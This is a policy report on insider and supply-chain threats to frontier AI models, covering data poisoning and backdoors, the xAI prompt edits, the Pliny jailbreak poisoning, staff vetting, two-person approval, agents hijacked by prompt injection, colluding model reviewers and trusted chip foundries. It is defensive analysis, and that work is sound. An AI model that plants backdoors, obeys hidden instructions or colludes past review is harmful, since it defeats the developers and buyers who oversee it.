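The best-known accusation of sabotage by an insider concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In August 2024 it dismissed an intern, who had legitimate access to his team's training systems, for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The case became public in October, after posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal, called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance has published little technical detail, and its account is one side of a dispute.

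The incidents at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, involved changes to the model's standing instructions, not its weights. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had added the line without approval. On 14 May, somebody changed the instructions again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said this person had bypassed its code review. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review, but did not name the person responsible.

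The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, took far longer to prepare. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, did useful work, and gradually earned the right to publish new versions. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones. A similar attack could reach AI developers, who depend on thousands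 of packages maintained by people they have never met, although this one did not target an AI model.

Text planted by outsiders also seems to have reached AI models. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. The attack required no access to DeepSeek, and it became known because the researcher co-wrote an account of it.

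The claim is difficult to check because DeepSeek hasn't released R1's training data, and a chatbot that searches the web can pick up planted text while answering, without any change to its weights. In his earlier post, Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. He pointed instead to xAI's Grok 4, which trained on posts from X that were full of Pliny's published tricks for bypassing safeguards. A short prompt containing Pliny's pseudonym was then enough to switch off Grok's safeguards, which nobody seems to have intended.

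It was just as unclear whether anyone intended Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, as users noticed it doing in July 2025. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Kwon and colleagues appear to cite this case as a sign that a deployed model can favour one person without disclosure to its users.

### Why so few cases are known

There appears to be no public case of an insider planting a backdoor or a secret loyalty in the weights of a released frontier model. This may be because it hardly ever happens. Thousands of people have had some access to these models over several years, and quarrels inside AI companies regularly reach the press. An employee who got caught would lose a well-paid career and might go to prison. A foreign intelligence service may also have better uses for a recruit, such as stealing the weights. If it wanted to get into the ministry's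 systems, it could look for ordinary software flaws, which are plentiful, instead of trying to influence a training run.

The other possibility is that successful attacks stay secret. Banerjee argues that, in state sabotage generally, victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicize it. The known incidents fit this explanation quite well. Grok's repeated mentions of South Africa were impossible to miss, and Freund might not have noticed the xz backdoor if it had been slightly faster. ByteDance knew about its intern for two months before it said anything publicly.

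The absence of known cases proves little about quiet backdoors. If there had been 12 of them, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.95^12, or about 54%. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Crude sabotage is harder to hide from colleagues, who usually notice when training fails, even if the company doesn't disclose the failure.

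The ministry can't estimate the probability of an attack from this record, but the evidence about what an insider could do is firmer. One competent engineer with access to post-training data could probably plant a simple backdoor, and anyone who wanted to read the ministry's secrets would have a motive to recruit that engineer.

### From laboratory models to a frontier run

None of these experiments altered a frontier model during its original training. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 57 times as many. Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. They may be right, since the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed as the clean data grew twentyfold, but nobody has published a test at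 DeepSeek-V3's scale.

Real training could be harder to corrupt than the experiments imply. Souly and colleagues put poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider's documents would have to get past the developer's filters. Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts and which now makes up much of post-training. Lamerton and Roger trained a small set of add-on weights and left the original model's weights unchanged. The researchers could also try again when something failed, but an attacker gets few chances at a training run that lasts for months and can't be sure of the result in advance. When Draganov and colleagues tried to make models favour 30 different public figures, the strength of the effect varied unpredictably from one figure to the next.

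However, a serious attacker would have advantages the researchers lacked. A state with someone inside the developer could rehearse the attack on a stolen checkpoint, test its data against the real filters and spend far more than an academic team.

Only a developer has the data, filters and computing power for a full rehearsal, in which one team plants poisoned data and another tries to find it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises, in which private security companies would try to poison frontier models. A buyer with enough leverage could ask its supplier whether it has ever run a rehearsal like this, and whether the poisoned data got through.

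## Vetting staff and limiting what one person can do

If one engineer with access to post-training data could plant a backdoor, the ministry will want to know who has that access. Excluding foreigners may seem like the obvious precaution because nationality is easy to check. In 2026 the US government twice treated the nationality of one developer's staff as a security problem, but neither episode produced a lasting rule.

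### The Pentagon and Anthropic's foreign staff

The Pentagon raised the issue during a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under both exclusion powers described earlier, sections 3252 and 4713.

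On 17 March, two weeks after that decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael signed a declaration in Anthropic's lawsuit in California. He argued that Anthropic's foreign staff, including Chinese nationals, increased the risk because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige them to help Chinese intelligence services. He reportedly accepted that other leading laboratories also employ foreigners, but had more confidence in those companies' security assurances and leaders. If so, he distinguished between the laboratories by how far he trusted their managers.

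Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its parallel case in Washington, answers that the concern applies to many other leading AI companies too. It adds that any danger from foreign employees would exist whatever the contract said about permitted uses. Yet the government had told the California court that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted its terms. This is a good defence against being singled out, but it would not reassure the ministry, which would still face the risk even if every laboratory shared it.

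The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Its 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) never mentions the foreign staff. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon regulations require an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who would be an obvious choice to judge whether a foreign state could put pressure on employees. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, had written it instead.

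By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but it still worried that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a vulnerability. She was judging only the evidence in front of her, so the ministry can't infer from this that the tests would work. Testing from outside usually missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into models.

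The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews exclusions under section 4713, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail and doesn't mention the foreign staff, so that argument seems to have played no part there either. The majority focused on Anthropic itself, holding that section 4713 applies to anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motives. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

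The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. That reading would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

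The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

Whatever happens on appeal, the majority identified a risk that staff vetting can't reduce. Even if every engineer at the ministry's supplier had a spotless record, the company could still decide to train the next version to refuse certain military tasks, and loyal employees would carry out the decision.

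### An export order that reached employees

The second episode began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the company would need a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Defence contractors and chip makers are used to this rule, but a chatbot company with customers worldwide is not set up to comply with it.

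Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone outside the company. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, without settling anything about future models or other laboratories. Administration officials had already considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had instead offered AI companies government help vetting their staff.

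The order was about who could use powerful models, not tampering. But a similar order could weaken a developer's defences against tampering if it removed a large share of the engineers overnight, leaving fewer people who understood the training code well enough to review each other's changes.

The order also used a different dividing line from Michael's declaration. US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a British engineer on a work visa would have lost access to the models, while a Chinese citizen with a green card would have kept it, even though China's intelligence law applies to Chinese citizens.

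### What nationality predicts

Nationality is relevant to vetting. Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty extends in practice, but a government can put pressure on an engineer in other ways, especially if the engineer's parents still live under its control. A background check may find nothing, because the engineer might be honest until somebody threatens their parents.

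Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while building ties with companies in China. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. He stole information, but someone with his access and motives might have altered a model instead.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute counted 1,485 people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them foreign-born. He put the annual chance that a foreign-born resident would be identified as a spy at about one in 2.2 million, against one in 13.1 million for a US-born resident. The foreign-born rate was about six times as high, but still extremely low. At that rate, a company with 5,000 foreign-born employees would average one case every 440 years.

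Neither number applies directly to an AI laboratory. Foreign intelligence services have far more reason to approach people who train frontier models than to approach the average resident, so the 440-year figure greatly understates the risk. The sixfold gap may also be misleading, because the count includes only people who were caught, and investigators who pay more attention to foreigners will catch more of them. The count also includes related offences, such as illegal exports, that have little to do with corrupting a product from the inside.

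A grievance may be a better warning sign of sabotage than nationality. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 sabotage cases from 1996 to 2002 in their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005). Most of the saboteurs had technical jobs and wanted revenge, usually after a setback at work such as a dismissal. The cases are old and none involved AI. But a rule against foreigners would not have stopped the intern whom ByteDance accused of disrupting its training runs, because he was working for a company in his own country.

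A strict nationality rule would also make it harder to recruit researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that, in 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. A laboratory that excluded them would probably fall behind, and some of them would go to work for its competitors in China. The rule could also make the ministry overconfident, since it would not cover labelling firms abroad or the people who write outside software.

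Asking about a person's ties to other countries makes more sense than using nationality as a proxy for them. US arms-export rules already take this approach in some cases. Just Security describes a provision under which a company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or ongoing contact with government agents. This would flag a naturalised citizen with a business partner in a foreign ministry, whom a passport check would miss, and clear many foreigners who have no such ties. The same rules are much stricter about Chinese nationals, for whom the government has a policy of denying licence applications.

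### Microsoft's digital escorts

A company can also let foreign engineers do the work while a trusted citizen supervises. Microsoft did this for years on the Pentagon's cloud systems, as ProPublica reported in July 2025 in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. Engineers in China helped maintain the systems but could not log in to them. They sent instructions to "digital escorts" in the United States, who had the necessary clearances and entered the commands.

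Many escorts knew far less about the systems than the engineers did. One told ProPublica that escorts had to trust the work was harmless because they couldn't tell. Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. Hegseth ordered a review and later an outside audit. There appears to be no public evidence that any of the engineers did damage, but an escort who couldn't understand a script would not have recognised an attack.

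The records showed that a cleared American had typed every command. A supplier could give the ministry equally impressive records, with a vetted employee's approval for every dataset, even if that employee had not understood the data. Skilled reviewers would help only somewhat, because even an expert could read the poisoned answers from the Phantom Transfer experiments and find nothing wrong.

### What clearances and background checks do

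An ordinary pre-employment check confirms a person's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and searches for a criminal record. It can expose a fraudulent applicant but is much less likely to expose one who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service.

A government security clearance requires a deeper investigation. In the United States the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, travel, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results under published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble, and automated checks continue after they grant the clearance. They look for reasons somebody might be disloyal or open to pressure. They can't detect a decision that the person has not yet made, and skilled liars do get through. Aldrich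 Ames, an American-born CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Clearances also cover only part of a developer's workforce. Anthropic has had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's security agency granted after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Such a clearance allows a company to do classified work, but only its senior managers and the staff who handle classified material need personal clearances, which are normally open only to US citizens. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that its cleared engineers would work on a model inside Pentagon systems only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. They would start that work after other people had chosen the training data and set the weights.

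Laboratories can't investigate their employees the way a government would. Many have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm for a background check must tell the person the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. Employees would then have little chance to correct mistakes, and giving them that chance is one reason California requires disclosure.

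Just Security proposes vetting employees more thoroughly the more harm they could do. Most would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

That scale suits export control, where the danger is that somebody takes something out, but the ministry also worries about tampering. A contractor who writes sample code reviews for post-training may never see the weights or query an unreleased model, so they would probably get only the lightest check on this scale. Yet that contractor would be well placed to teach the model to overlook a flaw in the ministry's code. The ministry should ask its supplier to rank people by what they can change as well as what they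 can copy.

### Limiting access step by step

Vetting will miss some people, so a developer also needs controls that work even when an employee is disloyal. For example, an engineer at the ministry's supplier might want to add 300 poisoned code reviews to the post-training data.

The developer can start with least privilege, which means giving each person only the access that their current task requires and removing it afterwards. For example, an engineer who works on speech recognition should not be able to write to the folder of code reviews. Least privilege doesn't stop someone whose job is to prepare code reviews, but it might reduce the number of people who could attempt this attack from several hundred to a dozen, few enough for the developer to vet properly.

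Under two-person approval, a second employee must approve each new dataset, each change to the training or filtering code, and each replacement of a checkpoint. The approval should apply to the hash of a particular file. Otherwise an engineer could show a colleague a clean dataset and swap in a poisoned one after the colleague approves it. The training software should also refuse any file without a valid approval, so that nobody can skip the step when a deadline is close.

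Requiring a second person offers less protection if the engineer can choose who it is. Suppose 200 employees can approve changes, and two of them, the engineer and an accomplice, work for an attacker. The accomplice will review every change if the engineer can choose her reviewer, but only about one in 200 if the system picks at random from the other 199 employees. However, a random reviewer may know nothing about code security, which would give the developer an escort problem like Microsoft's. A sensible compromise is to pick at random from people who understand the material, though that group may be small.

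Separating duties prevents one person from controlling several stages. The engineer who prepares the data should not also write the filter that checks it or run the tests that determine whether the model is released. Administrators of the approval system pose a particular risk, since one of them could create a fictitious colleague and approve her own change. They should not be able to submit data or code, and changes to the approval system should need a second signature.

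Logs then record who did what. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator with full control could recompute the whole chain, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside, such as an auditor or the ministry. These measures don't help if an entry was false when it was written. For example, prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

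Executives are the hardest people to restrict. A chief executive may have no password to the training cluster but can tell an administrator to make an exception, and can dismiss one who refuses. Someone at xAI bypassed code review to change Grok's instructions, and outsiders still don't know how senior that person was. A developer can require that every exception be reported automatically to a board member or an outside auditor, and it can give an outside party one of the keys needed to release new weights. Staff also need a protected way to report an improper order. These measures make a secret order harder to carry out, but the company can still change its model openly, which was the concern of the D.C. Circuit's majority.

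An auditor can test much of this. The best evidence would come from a staged attack, in which an authorised team tries to get a harmless marked file into a training run using only one employee's credentials. If the file gets in, the ministry knows that the company's practice doesn't match its written rules. A failed attempt shows only that one route was closed that day. Two colleagues working together could still get through, and so could anyone whose poisoned data looks innocent to an honest reviewer.

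### What laboratories promise

The main AI companies say they use some of these controls. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that more than one person must approve access to storage holding sensitive weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls with the release of Claude Opus 4, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

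Anthropic was also unusually explicit about the limits of the security standard it adopted for that model. The standard was meant to stop criminal gangs and most employees. It excluded insiders recruited by a state and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can obtain lasting access to the systems that process weights. The ministry would worry most about these two groups. Anthropic may still have had defences against them, but it didn't claim they would succeed. A company that says nothing about insiders may be no better protected.

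Many of these promises draw on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which grades security by the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. The first level covers amateurs, the second professionals who pick easy targets, and the third organised criminals and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth those states' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the same scale to recommend stronger security as its models become more capable.

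The scale is a useful shorthand for a buyer, but the word "insiders" at the third level could mislead. It is safer to read it as an employee acting alone. If a major intelligence service recruits the employee and supplies the tools, the attack belongs at the fourth or fifth level.

Other groups have since tried to turn the top level into requirements a laboratory could follow. The SL5 Task Force, named after RAND's fifth security level, has written a standard that proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. The standard combines personnel and technical measures, and an insider defence needs both.

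RAND's study and most of the companies' promises are about theft, so the ministry needs to check how much also applies to tampering. Some controls help against both, since an engineer who can't access the weights can't copy or replace them. A limit on outgoing data would slow down a thief but wouldn't stop anyone from adding poisoned examples. A supplier could reach a high level on RAND's scale and still let one contractor add post-training data without review. The ministry could ask the supplier to mark which of its controls apply to data, training code and reward models.

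### When the insider is an AI agent

The vetting described so far is designed for human insiders. An AI agent with permission to edit training code has no relatives to threaten, no debts and no travel history. The nearest equivalent of a background check is to investigate how the agent's own model was made, which is the question the ministry started with. Even a thorough check of the engineer who started the agent would not reveal whether somebody had poisoned that earlier model.

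An attacker can also take control of the agent in the middle of a task by hiding instructions in a web page, code comment or error message that it reads. An outsider who has never met anyone at the company might then be able to use a trusted engineer's credentials for a few minutes.

Two-person approval also needs rethinking. If one copy of a model writes a change and another approves it, the log contains two names, but both copies have the same weights, so a backdoor in one is probably in the other. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how to get useful code from a model that might be trying to insert backdoors. In some tests, a weaker, trusted model screened the code and passed the most suspicious samples to a human. They also tried using a second copy of the untrusted model as the reviewer, but had to add safeguards in case the copies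 recognised each other's work and colluded.

Having humans review everything would avoid the collusion, but agents can propose changes much faster than people can read them. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of changes a day will start to rely on the agent's own summaries, and will then understand little more than Microsoft's escorts did.

Limits on access work better than vetting here because they don't depend on anyone's character. A developer can give each agent its own identity instead of an engineer's, and restrict it to the files its task requires. Just Security recommends that laboratories log the inputs and outputs of their internal models for export-control reasons, and an investigator could use the same logs to find out what an agent had read before it made a strange change. The developer can also reserve human review for the few actions that matter most, such as adding post-training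 data or replacing a checkpoint. If the supplier says a person approves all of these, the ministry could ask how many each reviewer approves in a day.

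## What trusted chip foundries can and cannot assure

The US Department of Defense has faced a similar problem with computer chips for more than twenty years. It needs chips that nobody has tampered with but must buy them from an industry whose engineers and factories are spread around the world. It began by vetting people and sites, and later also tried to check manufacturing data. A government that wants a trustworthy AI model may be tempted to copy this programme, so how well it worked is relevant to the ministry.

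Engineers write a chip's design in a kind of code, then turn it into a layout showing where every transistor and wire goes. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the layout onto a silicon wafer using stencils called masks. Other firms may then package and test the chips.

### Vetted people and sites

In the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA) had its own chip plant, run by National Semiconductor, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). In 2004 the Department of Defense and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program and hired IBM to make sensitive chips. IBM was the department's only source of trusted leading-edge chips for the next decade, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015).

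A Pentagon agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), decides which chip suppliers count as trusted. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The agency accredits eight categories of service: design, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, testing, brokering, and aggregation. Each accreditation covers specific work at a specific site. For example, Mercury Systems, a defence electronics company, held an accreditation for brokering, packaging, assembly and testing in Arizona, and later won another for design in Massachusetts (Global Military Communications, *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems trusted supplier accreditation*, 2017).

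Accreditation includes security clearances for the facility and its staff, and DMEA reviews it every year. A trusted supplier must keep an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from anyone trying to work out what they do. It must also offer a reasonably secure supply.

Since 2012 the department's policy has required it to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for its most sensitive systems, but not for off-the-shelf chips. By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, but IBM was still the only one with the leading-edge technology the department needed.

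### Losing the leading edge

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories, which suggests that a government contract did little to make the business profitable. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States, but its main investor was an arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates. A US committee that screens foreign investment approved the deal, and the department moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary.

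In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided, for commercial reasons, to stop developing manufacturing processes below 12 nanometres (nm). The industry labels each generation of process in nanometres. The number no longer measures any particular part of a chip, but a smaller one means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The decision left the department without a trusted route to the most advanced chips, which hurt the programme more than the change of owner had.

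In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. Officials later explained why to the department's inspector general (DoD OIG, *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model*, 2022). Leading foundries have to recruit specialised engineers worldwide, so none could meet the trusted foundry rules and still compete. The foundries that did meet the rules were stuck with increasingly outdated technology.

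### Checking the manufacturing data

The department turned to quantifiable assurance, which starts by assuming that no purchase is safe. The team buying a chip analyses the threats to it, plans countermeasures and justifies any remaining risk. Independent reviewers then check the analysis and the plan.

Much of the evidence comes from data that manufacturers already collect for quality control. These records should show whether a batch of wafers sat idle for six hours without explanation, which may have given somebody time to tamper with it. They should also show whether the factory used different settings for one customer's batch. Nobody in the factory needs a clearance for these checks, but the factory has to share its data.

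The department tried an early version on a chip for military GPS receivers. The designers left the military functions out of the hardware so the armed forces could program them in after manufacture. In August 2019 the State Department confirmed that an unprogrammed chip of this kind was not subject to arms-export controls, which allowed a commercial foundry with foreign staff to make it. Approval for the whole approach took more than two years.

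Progress on new security standards was slow. Congress had set a deadline of 1 January 2021, but DoD OIG found that the department was still drafting them that October. Officials blamed a late start, the pandemic and staff turnover. The NSA was supposed to co-lead the work and analyse the threats, but it declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time.

The department and its own inspectors also disagreed about whether quantifiable assurance was meant to replace accreditation. The department's research office replied that it never was, and that nobody could plan a transition until the method was proven. Yet documents the office had given the inspectors said the method would "replace outdated security protocols" based on the trusted foundry. A congressional committee worried that the department was demanding proof that no security method could provide, and asked the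 Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review.

### What the 2023 panel found

Coleman assembled 27 experts from government, defence contractors, chip companies and universities. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presents their consensus that the department needed both approaches because they protect different things.

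The trusted foundry relies on cleared staff and mainly protects secrets. It gives the department good reason to believe that no unauthorised person has seen a classified design. It gives much less assurance against tampering, because it assumes that the factory's normal practices keep chips intact and does not check that they do. The panel thought it was reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing, but that this was impossible to prove.

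Quantifiable assurance relies on data and covers both design and manufacturing. It mainly protects integrity, meaning that the chip does what it should and nothing else. It can't satisfy rules that limit who may see classified or export-controlled information, and it works poorly in older factories that collect little data. The panel also rejected the name, because reviewers can judge evidence about a chip but can't calculate that it is, say, 94% trustworthy.

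The department's past programmes had concentrated on making masks and wafers. The panel judged these the least vulnerable stages at an advanced plant, because an attacker would find it extremely hard to alter a chip there unnoticed. It saw more danger in design, packaging, testing and configuration. The department had done less to protect those stages, even though it had more influence over most of them.

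Several panel members worked for companies such as Intel and Qualcomm, which could benefit from a finding that commercial factories are safe. But the panel also included the NSA's chief of hardware reverse engineering, whose job gives him no obvious reason to play down the risk. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because the slides include little of the underlying evidence and some of the briefings were classified.

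The panel had results from a pilot of quantifiable assurance, in which two defence contractors designed three chips for Intel and GlobalFoundries to make. Both manufacturers gave the government the data it asked for. The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data, but evaluation of the manufacturing data was still under way. Companies were reluctant to share proprietary information, and the files arrived in different formats. The design and manufacturing processes already recorded every item the reviewers wanted except the country of origin.

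DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in March 2023, and the panel found no plan to accredit a more advanced process. It also found that most of the department's chips were bought off the shelf, not through trusted suppliers. The quantifiable assurance pilot did not cover those chips either.

### Looking for a hardware trojan

The form of tampering the department worries about most is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Like a backdoor in a model, a trojan can stay dormant until a trigger arrives, such as a rare sequence of inputs. It could then leak an encryption key or shut the chip down. An engineer could add a trojan to the design, one could arrive in a block of circuitry licensed from another company, or someone at the foundry could add one by altering the layout.

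Before manufacture, reviewers can compare the design with its specification and look for circuits that serve no stated purpose. After manufacture, testers can feed the chip unusual inputs as well as normal ones. They can measure heat, or the faint light transistors emit when switching, to find activity in circuits that should be idle. They can also compare the chip's timing and power use with those of chips they believe to be clean. The most thorough method is to strip a sample chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so it gives no direct evidence about the others in the batch.

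Comparing a chip with its layout is a powerful way to detect a trojan added by the foundry, but it cannot detect one added by a designer, because the layout will contain it too. Reviewers then have to find the trojan in the design itself, and they may not have the whole design. In the GPS programme, licensing disputes left important blocks out of the files that contractors delivered, so reviewers could not fully rebuild the design to check it. The panel concluded that the national security agencies lacked the tools and staff to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips.

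### The programme since 2023

The Department of Defense has kept the trusted foundry and added alternatives to it. In September 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year, $3.1 billion contract for securely made chips at 12 nm and larger. The department's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) still requires accredited suppliers for custom military chips. If none is available, the head of the relevant military service or agency can approve another supplier after weighing the risks. Blessing found that the department had often waived its requirements because of cost or schedule.

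A second policy, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), lets buyers choose among accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" and other risk-based methods that a senior official approves. It no longer uses the word "quantifiable", as the panel would have wanted. Emil Michael, who later objected to Anthropic's foreign staff, signed it. The policy treats the use of an accredited supplier as evidence, alongside test results and a chip's security features.

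For the most advanced chips, the department now depends heavily on Intel. On 28 July 2026 Intel (2026) announced the end of RAMP-C, a five-year programme that helped defence contractors and commercial companies design chips for 18A, its leading American manufacturing process. The contractors tested early prototypes, and production is supposed to follow under Secure Enclave, for which the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024. Intel calls this manufacturing "trusted" but doesn't mention DMEA accreditation. Blessing warns that the department is unprepared for commercial decisions Intel might make about 18A. The department therefore risks repeating its experience with IBM.

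In August 2026, the NSA published a catalogue of deliberate threats to custom chips in 18 categories, including compromised design software and licensed circuitry, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The accompanying guidance is the first of three reports, each for a different level of assurance. Rambus, a chip technology company, notes that the guidance leaves the accreditation rule in place.

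### The chips that train frontier models

The accelerator chips that train frontier models fall almost entirely outside these regimes. The Taiwanese company TSMC made Nvidia's H100, a mainstay of training clusters from 2023, on a 5 nm-class process, which is much more advanced than the 12 nm limit of accreditation that year. TSMC has since started making some Nvidia chips in Arizona, but being in the US doesn't make the plant a trusted foundry.

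The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that foreign-owned companies make most of the advanced chips AI needs, in plants outside the United States. It adds that current policies therefore prevent the department from using these chips. That claim seems too broad, because the accreditation rule covers chips custom-made for military use, not accelerators on general sale. Google has its own accelerators custom-made, but for its data centres rather than for a weapon.

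The rules also apply to the department's own systems. If the ministry's supplier trains a model on a rented commercial cluster, the ministry is buying a model or a service, and no chip rule covers the cluster. A ministry that wanted accredited accelerators would have no obvious supplier. RAMP-C paid for Nvidia to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, and Nvidia has invested about $5 billion in Intel. However, *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others to* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the deal doesn't commit Nvidia to making any chips there.

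This gap may matter less than it seems. To teach a model to overlook one kind of security flaw, a trojan would have to act at the right moments among trillions of ordinary multiplications and shift the results in a useful direction, across thousands of chips. Poisoning the training data would be much easier. A trojan that stole weights or corrupted calculations is more plausible, as is one that leaked the secret key some chips use to sign statements about the code they ran. An attacker with that key could forge such statements.

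### Is a model like a chip?

The trusted foundry approach suits a product that has a fixed design, changes slowly, and is made in many identical units at a few sites. AI models differ on each point, though not every difference helps an attacker.

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its layout, but no equivalent document specifies what a model's weights should be. Repeating the training would not supply a reference either, because honest runs produce different weights. Once the developer has released a model, however, the released weights are a perfect reference for checking copies, and comparing hashes is far more exact than inspecting a chip under a microscope.

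Chip factories also make thousands of units from one design, so inspectors can destroy a few in testing and look for odd batches among the rest. A developer typically completes one full training run for each frontier model. The ministry can copy the finished model and test it as often as it likes without damaging it, but any corruption from the run will be in every copy, and the ministry has no independently made examples to compare them with.

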